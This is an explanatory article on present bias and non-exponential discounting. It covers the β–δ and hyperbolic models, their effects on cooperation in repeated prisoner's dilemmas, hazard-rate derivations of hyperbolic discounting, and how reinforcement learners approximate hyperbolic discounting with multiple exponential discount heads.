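# Present bias and non-exponential discounting in learning agents, and what they do to repeated cooperation

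## What are present bias and repeated cooperation?

Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. A present-biased person may prefer a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one while both are in the future, then switch to the smaller one when it becomes available. Repeated cooperation is cooperation between partners who meet again and again, even though each could gain today by letting the other down. It is studied in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Present bias matters for repeated cooperation because each player gives something up now in return for the partner's good behaviour later, so cooperation lasts only if the players give enough weight to the future.

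Most research on present bias looks at decisions people make alone, such as how much to save, whether to smoke or how much to work. Chade, Prokopovych and Smith (2008), in *Repeated games with present-biased preferences*, study present-biased people who play a repeated game with each other.

### The prisoner's dilemma and its repetition

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a conflict between private gain and joint gain. Two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows the payoffs for one player, and the other player's payoffs follow the same pattern.

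| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

A player gets 5 rather than 3 by defecting against a cooperator, and 1 rather than 0 by defecting against a defector, so defecting is better whatever the other player does. Two players who reason this way get 1 each, although both would get 3 if they cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only its own choice.

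Repeating the game does not by itself give players a reason to cooperate. If both players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, since nothing follows. Cooperating in the second-to-last round then cannot affect the last, so they have no reason to cooperate there either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) treats this as the classic case, where the only equilibrium is for both players to defect in every round. It adds that people often do seem to cooperate in long but finite games, which the simple argument cannot explain. Theorists therefore study infinite repetition, where no round is the last.

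The usual way to add up an infinite stream of payoffs is with a discount factor, a number δ between 0 and 1 that multiplies a payoff once for every period of delay. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, writes this number as γ. The discount factor can measure impatience, where the player will certainly receive the later payoff but cares less about it. It can also be the probability that there will be another round. Frechette and Yuksel (2016) describe the laboratory version of this second case, in which the game continues after each round with a known probability δ and otherwise ends. If δ is 0.75, the game lasts four rounds on average, and a point due three rounds from now is worth about 0.42 points today, because that is the probability of reaching that round. An impatient player whose game may also end multiplies the two factors,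 so a patience of 0.9 and a continuation probability of 0.8 give a combined factor of 0.72.

For a player who adds up expected payoffs, the two readings lead to the same calculation as long as the chance of continuing is known and constant. If that chance is uncertain, the discount curve can become hyperbolic. The second reading lets experimenters study "infinite" games in sessions that have to end. In *Cooperation under the shadow of the future*, Dal Bó ended repeated prisoner's dilemmas at random and found more cooperation when the probability of continuation was higher.

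### Threats, and what patient players can sustain

The simplest strategy that uses future rounds to sustain cooperation is grim trigger, which cooperates until someone defects and then defects for good. A player who defects against it gains 2 in the current round (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). Whether the loss outweighs the gain depends on how much weight the player gives the future, and for an ordinary exponential discounter in this game, a δ of one half is just enough. But *Facing the Grim Truth*, an experimental study of people playing against programmed opponents, starts from the observation that a significant share of subjects always defect even when grim trigger could be an equilibrium. It also notes the opposite pattern, in which some people cooperate even when there is only one round.

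Grim trigger deters defection through the gap between two continuation payoffs. A continuation payoff is the average payoff per round from the next round on, weighted by δ alone. It is 3 after a round of mutual cooperation and 1 after a defection. A larger gap deters more, but the punished player's payoff can't be pushed below the minmax payoff, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who responds as well as it can. In the prisoner's dilemma, the worst the other player can do is defect, and the best response is to defect as well, so the minmax payoff is 1.

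A threat also has to be believable. A Nash equilibrium can rely on a punishment that nobody would want to inflict, as long as it never has to be carried out. Subgame perfection is stricter because it requires each player's strategy to be a best response after every possible history, including those in which someone has already broken the arrangement. Grim trigger meets this requirement for exponential discounters who are patient enough. Once both players expect permanent defection, a player who cooperated alone would get 0 instead of 1.

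This case is easy because the punishment is also what each player would do in a single round. In many other games, the harshest punishment also hurts the punisher. Fudenberg and Maskin point out that punishers then need an incentive to carry it out, which must come from further threats or rewards. In their two-player construction, if either player deviates, each limits the other's payoff as much as it can for a fixed number of rounds, and then both return to cooperating. Any deviation during the punishment restarts it.

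By the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain in equilibrium any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than its minmax payoff. Payoffs are feasible if some mixture of the game's outcomes over time produces them as averages. Steady cooperation at 3 each meets both conditions. So does an unequal arrangement in which both players cooperate in half the rounds and the first player defects alone in the other half, which gives them averages of 4 and 1.5. Fudenberg and Maskin proved the subgame-perfect version with discounting for every two-player game. For larger groups they needed an extra condition on the set of payoffs, which allows the group to reward the members who carried out a punishment.

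The theorem describes which outcomes are possible but does not predict which one players will reach. For example, permanent defection remains an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma no matter how patient the players are. The theorem also assumes exponential discounting, under which a player's ranking of two future courses of action stays the same when the time comes to choose between them, whereas under present bias that ranking can change.

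### Three ways to discount

Exponential discounting gives a payoff at delay t the weight δ^t. Each further period of delay reduces that weight by the same proportion, whether it is the first or the thirtieth.

Hyperbolic discounting gives it the weight 1/(1+kt), where a larger k means a steeper fall. The weight drops fast at first and slowly later. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, traces the family of such curves to experiments on animal behaviour by the psychologists Chung and Herrnstein, which later researchers extended to human subjects. The general form has two parameters, (1+αt)^(−γ/α), and becomes the simple hyperbola when the two are equal. (This γ has nothing to do with the discount factor of reinforcement learning.)

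Quasi-hyperbolic discounting, or β–δ discounting, gives rewards in successive periods, starting with the present, the weights 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on, with β below 1. The factor β reduces the weight of every future reward by the same proportion, and the weights fall exponentially after the first delay. Laibson chose this form because it imitates the main feature of the hyperbola and keeps most of the convenience of the exponential. The table compares the three curves using illustrative parameter values.

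| Delay in periods | Exponential (δ = 0.9) | Hyperbolic (k = 0.25) | β–δ (β = 0.6, δ = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| 11 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| 30 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

Each of these players now chooses between 10 points at one date and 12 points one period later. In the first case, the earlier date is ten periods away. The exponential player values the two options at 3.49 and 3.77, the hyperbolic player at 2.86 and 3.20, and the β–δ player at 3.59 and 4.10, so all three prefer to wait for the 12.

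After ten periods, the 10 points are available immediately. The exponential player compares 10 with 10.8 and still waits. The hyperbolic player compares 10 with 9.6 and takes the 10. So does the β–δ player, for whom the 12 points are now worth only 6.84. This switch is called a preference reversal. The property behind it is time inconsistency, which means ranking the same dated options differently as time passes, without new information. The hyperbolic player is already indifferent one period before the 10 points become available, whereas the β–δ player still prefers to wait then and switches only once they are immediate.

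Present bias also leads people to put off costs. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) imagine a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. They suppose that virtually everyone asked in February would choose the seven hours, but that most people would put the work off when April 1 came. In β–δ terms, if δ is so close to 1 that a two-week delay hardly matters, the person on April 1 compares 7 with 8β and delays whenever β is below 0.875. The example relies on common experience rather than measurement, but it suggests that even a fairly mild bias can change behaviour.

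Exponential discounting is the only one of the three curves that avoids such reversals, and no curve of any other shape always avoids them. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved this for a consumer spreading a fixed stock over time. In discrete periods, two dates that are ten and eleven periods away will be nine and ten periods away after one period, and eventually zero and one. For the player never to change its mind, whatever the payoffs at those dates, the ratio between the two discount weights must be the same at every step. Only an exponential curve has a constant ratio from each delay to the next.

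The result concerns discounting by distance from the present. Strotz allows that a person may also put extra weight on a particular calendar date, and his example is champagne on a birthday. That weight does not grow as the day approaches, so it causes no inconsistency.

### Impatience is not present bias

In everyday speech, "impatient" covers both a low δ and a β below 1. Comparing two players with the same overall concern for the future shows how these differ. One is an exponential discounter with δ equal to 2/3. The other has β equal to 1/3 and δ equal to 6/7, values that Chade and colleagues use in an example. Both players put a weight of 1 on the present and a total weight of 2 on all future periods.

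Suppose each player chooses between a payoff of 10 and a later payoff of 12. If the 10 is available now, the exponential player multiplies the 12 by 2/3, gets 8, and takes the 10. It would make the same choice if both dates were a year further away, so its preference doesn't change as the dates approach. The β–δ player also takes the 10 when it is available now, because the 12 is worth about 3.4 to it. When both dates are in the future, β reduces both payoffs by the same factor and doesn't affect the comparison. The 12 is then multiplied only by 6/7, which gives about 10.3, so the player prefers to wait.

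An observer cannot tell which kind of player chose the immediate 10 without also seeing how that player chooses between the later pair of dates. A player who defects may just have a low δ, so defection alone does not show that present bias harms cooperation. With β and δ, a theorist can change the bias without changing long-run patience. The hyperbola is less helpful because its one parameter, k, governs both how steeply the player discounts and how far its choices reverse.

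### Players who foresee their bias and players who do not

A time-inconsistent player makes plans that it will later want to abandon, and how it responds depends on whether it foresees this. The player at each date is usually modeled as a separate decision-maker, or "self", who controls only the current action and must form expectations about later selves.

A sophisticated player foresees that its later selves will be biased too. A naive player knows that it favours the present today but believes that its later selves will not. Both have the same β and δ and differ only in what they expect of themselves. O'Donoghue and Rabin see signs of both in people. Someone who pays for an alcohol clinic or joins a savings club to limit their own later choices must expect to be tempted. Smokers who repeatedly fail to quit, yet keep predicting that they will have the willpower tomorrow, seem to underestimate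 how tempted they will be.

Strotz had already described two approaches open to a player with this foresight. It can precommit by removing its own future options or attaching a penalty to them. If it can't precommit, it can look for "the best plan among those that he will actually follow". The second approach applies in most repeated games, where nothing binds a player's future moves.

A present-biased player who foresees their own bias can act less patiently than one who doesn't. Haan and Hauck (2023), in *Games with possibly naive present-biased players*, consider a person who has one unit of wealth to spend over three periods, with δ = 1 and utility equal to the square root of spending. An unbiased person spends a third in each period. With β = 1/2, a naive person spends 0.67 in the first period and plans to spend 0.17 in each of the other two. But the bias persists in the second period,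 so they spend 0.27 then and leave only 0.07 for the third. A sophisticated person spends slightly more in the first period, 0.69, because they know that most of what they leave will be spent in the second period, which makes saving less attractive.

O'Donoghue and Rabin find the same double effect in a model of a task that a person must do exactly once. When the costs are immediate, as in writing a paper, sophistication reduces procrastination. When the rewards are immediate, sophistication can make the person give in sooner. Someone who expects to give in near the end sees less point in holding out just before then, and the same reasoning carries back to earlier periods. They compare this to how cooperation unravels in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma.

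These ideas developed over about forty years. Strotz identified the inconsistency and the two responses to it. The β–δ weights come from *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth* (Phelps and Pollak, 1968), which applied them to a succession of generations, each favouring itself over all its descendants. Phelps and Pollak called the case without the extra cut "perfect altruism". In their definition, quoted in *Perfect and total altruism* (2008), each generation treats the trade-off between itself and the next just as it treats the trade-off between any later generation and its successor. Laibson applied the same weights to successive selves within one person to explain why people hold savings they cannot easily touch. O'Donoghue and Rabin coined the term "present-biased preferences" and centred their analysis on the contrast between sophisticated and naive people.

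Present bias can undermine cooperation in a repeated game in two ways. First, a player who cooperates gives up points in the current round, which the bias favors, in return for later payoffs that are all reduced by the extra discount β. Second, a player may plan to punish defectors but decide against it when the time comes. Suppose that punishing a defector loses the punisher 2 points immediately and gains it 3 points one period later. Well in advance, the β–δ player from the table weighs 2 against 2.85 and intends to punish. When the time comes, it weighs 2 against 1.71 and would rather not. The questions are therefore whether present-biased players can sustain cooperation at all and whether they will carry out the punishments they threaten.

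## Why does uncertainty about survival lead to hyperbolic discounting?

A player discounts exponentially if it knows that a game has the same chance of continuing after every round and knows what that chance is. Often, though, a player has only a rough idea of the chance. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, showed that such a player may discount hyperbolically, even if its only reason for discounting later payoffs is that they may not arrive.

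### The derivation

The hazard rate, λ, is the chance per unit of time that something stops a payoff from arriving. The agent may die, the partner may leave, or a competitor may take the reward first. If the hazard rate is constant, the probability that nothing has gone wrong by time t is e^(−λt). A risk-neutral agent, which values a gamble at its average payoff, multiplies a reward at delay t by this probability. This is exponential discounting, with a discount factor of e^(−λ) per period. For example, a hazard rate of 0.105 gives a discount factor of 0.9. In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) interpret γ, the discount factor in reinforcement learning, in the same way, so choosing a single γ amounts to being certain about the hazard rate.

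Now suppose that the agent knows the hazard is constant but doesn't know how large it is. Its belief takes the form of a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of λ. In Sozou's central case the prior is itself exponential, with density (1/k)e^(−λ/k) and mean k, so that small hazards are more likely than large ones. The weight on a payoff at delay t is then the average of e^(−λt) over this prior:

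∫₀^∞ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

This is exactly the hyperbola, and its steepness k is the average hazard the agent expects.

A simpler example shows why averaging has this effect. Suppose the hazard is either 0.1 or 1, with equal probability. The average chance of survival falls by 36 per cent over the first period but by only 10 per cent over the sixth. If the hazard is 1, the payoff is almost certainly gone after five periods, so nearly all the remaining chance of survival comes from the case where the hazard is 0.1.

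### What other beliefs give

The exact hyperbola depends on the exponential prior. A gamma prior, with mean m and shape n, is more flexible. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) gives the resulting discount weight as (1 + mt/n)^(−n). When n = 1, the prior is Sozou's exponential and the discount curve is the simple hyperbola. As n grows, the belief concentrates around m and the discount curve approaches an exponential. The formula is Loewenstein and Prelec's generalized hyperbola, the two-parameter form given earlier. The table shows the weights for four beliefs that share a mean hazard of 0.25 and differ only in how uncertain the agent is.

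| Delay | Very uncertain (n = 0.5) | Exponential prior (n = 1) | Fairly sure (n = 4) | Certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 30 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The four agents give nearly the same weight to a payoff one period away. The most uncertain agent gives a payoff 30 periods away several hundred times the weight that the certain agent does, although both expect the same hazard on average.

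A cruder belief produces β–δ discounting. In *Diminishing Impatience*, Halevy (2005) supposes that a fraction r of promises are never kept and the rest always are. Every future payoff then loses the same share r of its value, however distant it is, on top of ordinary exponential discounting. This gives β–δ weights with β equal to 1 − r. If 40 per cent of promises are never kept, an agent with a δ of 0.95 has the same weights as the β–δ player with a β of 0.6, even though it has no special preference for the present.

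### Does the agent change its mind?

So far the agent has made only one choice, at the start. Whether it is time-inconsistent depends on how it chooses later, when it has learned from surviving a while that it probably faces a low hazard.

Bayes' rule says how far the belief should move. The probability of surviving s periods under hazard λ is e^(−λs), and multiplying the prior by this gives a density proportional to e^(−λ(1/k + s)). That is another exponential distribution, with mean k/(1 + ks). If k is 1, nine periods of survival cut the expected hazard to 0.1. The agent's new discount curve is the hyperbola with this smaller steepness:

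1 / (1 + kt/(1 + ks)) = (1 + ks)/(1 + ks + kt)

The old curve gave a payoff at date s + t the weight 1/(1 + ks + kt). The new weight is the old one multiplied by 1 + ks. Because this multiplier is the same for every future date, it cancels when the agent compares payoffs at two dates, so the agent ranks them as it did before.

The hyperbolic player, with a k of 0.25, planned to wait for 12 points rather than take 10 points one period earlier. It took the 10 once they were available because it applied its original discount curve again from that date. An agent that updates has by then lowered its k to 0.071, so it values the later 12 points at 11.2, which is more than 10, and waits as planned.

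Preference reversals therefore require an agent that resets, using the original curve at every decision as though it had just arrived. If the hazard took a new random value from the same prior each period, the chance of surviving any one period would be 1/(1 + k) and the chance of surviving t periods would be 1/(1 + k)^t, so the correct curve would be exponential. A changing hazard therefore doesn't justify resetting. The resetting agent is inconsistent because it assumes a fixed hazard when it plans but a new one each time it acts.

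Halevy proves a general version for an agent that divides up a stock of wealth over time and may lose it, or die, at any moment. If the agent updates by Bayes' rule, it is time-consistent exactly when its pure time preference (how it would discount payoffs that were certain to arrive) is exponential, however the hazard varies over time. This doesn't contradict Strotz, whose theorem concerns an agent that uses the same discount curve at every date, because the updating agent's curve changes.

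Halevy reports that the same result holds in a 1999 paper by Azfar, which adds exponential impatience to Sozou's unknown hazard. But Azfar also noted that averaging over an unknown discount rate, rather than an unknown hazard, does lead to inconsistent choices. A plausible reason is that survival gives the agent evidence about danger but not about how patient it should be, so it has no basis for revising the average.

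Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, observe that researchers use "hyperbolic discounting" in two senses. It can mean that a person is more patient when choosing between two distant dates than between two near ones, or that a person changes their mind about the same two dates as they approach. Sozou's model yields hyperbolic discounting only in the first sense.

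They add that this explanation predicts the reverse of ordinary procrastination. Someone who decides in February to do a tax return on April 1 should be even more determined by late March, because the task is still there and the hazard therefore looks lower. This prediction seems too strong. The choice between April 1 and April 15 matters only if the task still exists on April 1, so a careful planner already assumes in February that it will, and learns nothing relevant when it does. In the points example, the later reward is worth 1.12 times the earlier one both before and after the wait. The agent does become more patient in new choices with the same delays.

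### A relationship that may end

In a repeated game, the hazard is the chance that the relationship ends. *Strategically influencing an uncertain future* points out that no fixed δ can represent the discounted payoffs when players are unsure of the continuation probability.

Suppose a player can do its partner a favour each period at a cost of 2 points. The partner returns it one period later, worth 3 points, provided that the relationship still exists. The player has an exponential prior with a k of 1. (A single returned favour keeps the example simple, since hyperbolic weights on an endless stream of payoffs add up to infinity.)

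| Periods the relationship has lasted | Hazard expected by the updating player | Value of the return to the updating player | Value of the return to the resetting player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 2.73 | 1.50 |

Both players refuse at the start, because they value the return at 1.5, which is less than the cost of 2. The updating player is indifferent after one period and willing after that. The resetting player never does the favour, although it always intends to do so later. At the start, it gives a cost in period 9 a weight of 1/10 and a return in period 10 a weight of 1/11, so it values the cost at 0.2 and the return at 0.27, and plans to help. In period 9, it values the cost at 2 and the return at 1.5, and refuses.

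Cooperating with the updating player is therefore hardest at the beginning, which suggests starting with small favours and raising the stakes as the relationship lasts. Cooperating with the resetting player, which is present-biased in the full sense, does not get easier over time.

How much patience a player should carry over to a new partner depends on whether the risk comes from the partner or the environment. Halevy gives the example of a new acquaintance. One is more likely to lose track of her in the first week than in the week after a year, if one still knows where she is by then. When a player meets someone new, it should return to its original belief if the risk was specific to the old partner, but keep what it has learned if the risk comes from the environment.

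Survival alone never makes the agent certain of its hazard rate. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, show that with a gamma prior, survival lowers the expected hazard but leaves the shape n unchanged, so the discount curve flattens but remains hyperbolic. The agent learns more from observing endings, because each one under the same hazard raises n by one. A player that starts with an exponential prior (n = 1) and sees four relationships end has an n of 5 and discounts nearly exponentially over short delays. Ali (2023), in *Non-exponential Reward Discounting in Reinforcement Learning*, concludes that an agent able to estimate its hazard rate could use the matching exponential discount factor.

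An artificial agent can be of either type. Schultheis and colleagues build one that updates, so its estimated values depend on elapsed time as well as on the current state. They point out that the method of Fedus and colleagues, which combines values learned under many exponential discount factors, produces a policy that doesn't vary with elapsed time.

### Other routes to the same curve

Dasgupta and Maskin look for an account in which the agent actually switches. They keep the hazard constant and known but make the timing of the payoff uncertain. Their example is a blackbird that can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush. The blackberries are worth more but ripen later, and either crop may ripen early. The hazard is that crows may eat the fruit first.

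Suppose the raspberries are worth 10 when ripe and will most likely ripen on day 5, while the blackberries are worth 14 and will most likely ripen on day 10. Each crop has a 5 per cent chance of ripening on any earlier day, and the crows arrive at a rate of 0.1 a day. On day 0, the blackberries have an expected value of 7.0 and the raspberries 6.5, so the bird watches the blackberries. Much of their value comes from the 50 per cent chance that they ripen early. If neither crop has ripened as day 5 arrives, the raspberries are worth 10 and the blackberries only 9.3. The bird is then right to switch, because it has learned that the blackberries did not ripen in the first five days.

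This switch is a response to new information, so the bird wouldn't want to bind itself in advance. Dasgupta and Maskin attribute inconsistency to evolution. They suppose that animals inherit urges suited to the typical mixture of early and late payoffs and can't observe the mixture in a particular case. When a payoff has a fixed date, the urge to switch remains even though the reason for it is gone. That would explain how a resetting agent could arise. However, the result depends on some conditions on the timing. If only the nearer payoff can arrive early during some interval, waiting through that interval makes that payoff less attractive, and the switch need not occur.

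Another derivation needs no uncertainty. *Microfoundations of Discounting* (2019) notes a long-established result in biology and psychology that hyperbolic discounting is consistent with maximizing the rate at which resources grow. A forager that spends four periods travelling between meals and then waits D periods for a meal worth V earns V/(4 + D) per period. Ranking meals by this rate gives the same order as a hyperbola with a k of 0.25. The steepness comes from the travel time, which an observer can measure, rather than from a belief, as in Sozou's account. Dasgupta and Maskin accept that this theory can produce reversals like the one in the tax example, but find it unclear how to reconcile maximizing a rate with the more usual goal of maximizing a total.

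### Does human discounting fit the hazard account?

The risk of death is too small to explain how steeply people discount. Tannira and Bettencourt report that mortality alone predicts discount rates ten to a hundred times lower than the rates researchers measure in humans and animals.

The risk of death also rises with age after childhood, whereas hyperbolic discounting requires the perceived hazard to fall. Halevy shows that learning can in principle outweigh ageing. If the hazard grows at a rate b and the agent has an exponential prior over its initial level, the perceived hazard falls over time only if the expected initial level is higher than b. In their model of retirement, Tannira and Bettencourt let the age-related part of human mortality grow by about 9 per cent a year. At that rate, a person would have to start out expecting a yearly risk of death above 9 per cent, but the life-table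 figures Tannira and Bettencourt quote for age 65 are between 1 and 1.6 per cent. A more spread-out prior would weaken this requirement. Even so, the hazard account is more plausible for broken promises and ended relationships, which are far more common than death.

Some evidence suggests that trust affects people's willingness to wait. Halevy cites a 1956 experiment in which children chose delayed rewards more often after Mahrer strengthened their trust in the person promising the reward. *Subjective Hazard Rates Rationalize "Irrational" Temporal Preferences* (Luhmann and Bixter, 2014) also points to the risks that people perceive in waiting.

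Takahashi, Ikeda and Hasegawa (2007), in *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards*, tested Sozou's account with 31 students in Tokyo. The students chose between smaller immediate sums and an imaginary 1,000 yen delayed by one week to 25 years, then estimated how likely they were to receive the delayed money. A hyperbola fitted these estimates better than an exponential did, as Sozou's account requires, and the decline in the estimates was related to how the students discounted delayed money.

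Takahashi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that perceived risk does not explain the discounting. They calculated each student's sensitivity to risk, meaning how much the student devalued delayed money for a given perceived risk, and found no significant correlation with the student's discount rate. This is weaker evidence against Sozou than it appears, because if he were exactly right, every student would multiply the sum by the probability of receiving it. They would then all have the same sensitivity, which couldn't correlate with anything. A better test would be whether each student's discount rate equals the rate at which their estimated probability falls. The study was also small, and the students gave their estimates after choosing, so they may have been justifying their choices.

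Attitudes to risk complicate the measurement further. Cavatorta and Groom (2019) extend Sozou's argument to payoffs that are not fully credible and find that, depending on people's risk preferences, an observer can mistake exponential discounters for hyperbolic ones. Halevy describes two explanations that do not involve risk. Read found that people discount a long delay more heavily when it is divided into shorter ones, and Rubinstein proposed that people ignore whichever difference looks small. For example, ten years and eleven years seem alike, so people choose the larger, later sum.

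Most of this evidence can't show whether people update or reset. Halevy noted in 2005 that every experiment he knew of on this question had asked people about near and distant dates on a single occasion, when both types give the same answers. An experimenter has to ask the same people about the same choice again later to tell the two types apart.

Rachlin and Green began experiments on pigeons in 1972 that did something close to this. As Dasgupta and Maskin summarize them, a pigeon chose between a small early portion of food and a larger late one, and could switch before the early portion arrived. Many that had chosen the larger portion switched. Pecking a third key removed the chance to switch, and few birds pecked it at first. Over many rounds, a large share of the frequent switchers learned to peck it and then waited for the larger portion, though an updating agent would gain nothing from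 doing so.

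## How does a reinforcement learner come to discount non-exponentially?

Reinforcement learners usually discount exponentially because the most common training method depends on it. A learner estimates Q(s, a), the total discounted reward it can expect after taking action a in state s. Waiting until the end of a task to observe that total would be slow, so most learners use temporal-difference learning. After each step, the learner adds the reward it received to its discounted estimate for the next state, then moves its old estimate towards that sum. Using one estimate to correct another is called bootstrapping.

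### Why bootstrapping needs an exponential curve

The rule behind this shortcut is the Bellman equation. If the agent receives reward r, reaches state s′ and takes action a′ there, then on average

Q(s, a) = r + γ Q(s′, a′)

The Bellman equation works because exponential weights keep their proportions over time. Today, the next three rewards have weights γ, γ² and γ³. One step later, the same rewards have weights 1, γ and γ², so multiplying the later valuation by γ gives today's.

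Under hyperbolic discounting, no single multiplier converts a reward's value in the next state into its value one step earlier. If k is 1, rewards one, two and three steps away have weights 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. One step later, the same rewards have weights 1, 1/2 and 1/3, so the multipliers would have to be 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. Suppose the next state leads either to 10 points at once or to 20 points after one more step. Both are worth 10 in that state, but one step earlier they are worth 5 and 6.67. A learner that has stored only the number 10 for the next state can't tell which of these two values is correct.

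Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, show the same problem with a ten-step delay. An agent may spend all ten time steps in one state, or one step in each of ten successive states. The delay is the same, so the discount should be too. But if k is 1, applying the hyperbolic discount once to the whole delay gives a weight of 1/11, whereas applying the one-step discount ten times gives 1/1024, because repeating a fixed one-step discount produces exponential discounting.

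One solution is to let the stored values depend on elapsed time, as the updating agent of Schultheis and colleagues does. Such an agent can use discount factors of 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 for the first three steps, which multiply to give the correct cumulative weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. Schultheis and colleagues work in continuous time, where the Bellman equation becomes a differential equation and the discount rate falls as time passes.

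### Building a hyperbola from exponentials

A resetting agent, which applies the same hyperbola afresh at every step, needs another method. Fedus and colleagues start from the identity

∫₀¹ γ^(kt) dγ = 1/(1 + kt)

A hyperbolic discount curve is an average of exponential curves, one for each γ between 0 and 1. The Bellman equation works for each exponential curve, so a program can learn a separate set of values for each discount factor γ^k and average them. The average is the hyperbolic value, provided that all the sets are computed for the same future behaviour.

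An equivalent version leaves the discount factors as they are and gives them unequal weights:

1/(1 + kt) = ∫₀¹ w(γ) γ^t dγ, with w(γ) = (1/k) γ^(1/k − 1)

The weight w(γ) is Sozou's exponential prior over hazard rates, rewritten in terms of γ. If the agent instead considers every hazard rate between 0 and k equally likely, it discounts a reward at delay t by a factor of (1 − e^(−kt))/(kt).

β–δ discounting needs only two exponentials. One has γ = 0 and counts only the immediate reward, and the other has γ = δ. Weighting them by 1 − β and β gives 1 for the present and βδ^t for every later period.

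Matching the hyperbola exactly would take infinitely many exponentials, so Fedus and colleagues approximate it with a small number. Their neural network processes the state in shared layers, then branches into several small output layers, called heads, each of which learns Q-values for one γ. The agent multiplies each head's value by w(γ) and by the gap to the next γ, and adds up the results.

The choice of γ matters a lot for distant rewards. The table compares the true hyperbola for k = 1 with the weights that ten heads with evenly spaced values of γ (0, 0.1, ..., 0.9) would produce.

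| Delay | True hyperbola | Ten evenly spaced heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 30 | 0.032 | 0.004 |

Only heads with γ close to 1 respond to distant rewards, and an evenly spaced set has few of them, so Fedus and colleagues favour large values of γ. But learning can become unstable as γ approaches 1, so they first choose a maximum value, γ_max, that they know to be stable. With n heads, they then solve γ_max = (1 − bⁿ)^k for b, which fixes the spacing.

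Leaving out every γ above γ_max multiplies the weight at delay t by an additional γ_max^t, apart from a constant that affects all rewards equally. If γ_max is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps only 37 per cent of its hyperbolic weight relative to an immediate one, and a reward 500 steps away keeps less than 1 per cent. The agent's curve is therefore close to a hyperbola over short delays but falls roughly exponentially over long ones. The cut-off also keeps the value of an endless stream of rewards finite. A true hyperbola would make it infinite, which is why Fedus and colleagues limit their theory to tasks that end.

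### From voting micro-agents to Pathworld

Kurth-Nelson and Redish had already built a hyperbolic learner out of exponential ones. It consists of many "µAgents", each with its own discount factor, value estimates and belief about the current state. The µAgents vote on what the whole agent does. Their discount factors are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so by the identity above the average of their discount curves approaches a hyperbola with a k of 1 per time step, and dozens of µAgents are enough to come close. Fedus and colleagues replace the vote with a weighted sum, which lets them choose k or use a different curve.

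Kurth-Nelson and Redish measured how their agent discounts by simulating a procedure that Mazur designed for animals. The agent chooses between two levers, one for a small reward after a fixed delay and one for a larger reward after a longer delay. The experimenter adjusts the longer delay until the agent chooses both levers equally often over 300 trials, then repeats this for other fixed delays. An exponential discounter will wait the same number of extra steps for the larger reward whatever the fixed delay. A hyperbolic discounter with a k of 1 will wait up to 2D + 1 steps for a reward twice as large as one available after D steps. Plotting the longer delay against the fixed one therefore gives a slope of 1 for the exponential discounter and 2 for the hyperbolic one. In the simulations, the slope matched the ratio of the rewards, as expected for a hyperbolic discounter.

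Fedus and colleagues test the accuracy of their sum in Pathworld, a small environment in which the agent chooses one of several paths and follows it to the end. Path i pays i points but takes i² steps. During training the agent cannot die, and it learns hyperbolically discounted values. In the test, each episode has a hidden hazard rate drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 0.05, and the agent may die before it reaches the reward. A path's true value is therefore i/(1 + 0.05i²). The table gives the mean squared error of the agents' estimates.

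| True hazard | Agent | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential distribution, mean 0.05 | Hyperbolic, k = 0.05 | 0.002 |
| | Hyperbolic, k = 0.1 | 0.493 |
| | Hyperbolic, k = 0.025 | 0.814 |
| | Hyperbolic, k = 0.2 | 1.281 |
| | Various single values of γ | 0.566 to 2.809 |
| Uniform distribution, same mean | Hyperbolic | 0.235 |
| | Exponential, γ = 0.975 | 0.266 |
| | Exponential, γ = 0.95 or 0.99 | 0.470 or 4.029 |

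The hyperbolic agent is almost exactly right when its k matches the environment, which confirms that the sum works. Its advantage over an exponential agent is less reliable when its beliefs about the environment are wrong. Fedus and colleagues write that an agent whose k is off by a factor of two still generally does better than one with a single γ. But the most accurate single γ, with an error of 0.566, is more accurate than the hyperbolic agent whose k is half the true value. Under the uniform distribution, the hyperbolic agent is only slightly more accurate than an exponential one with a well-chosen γ.

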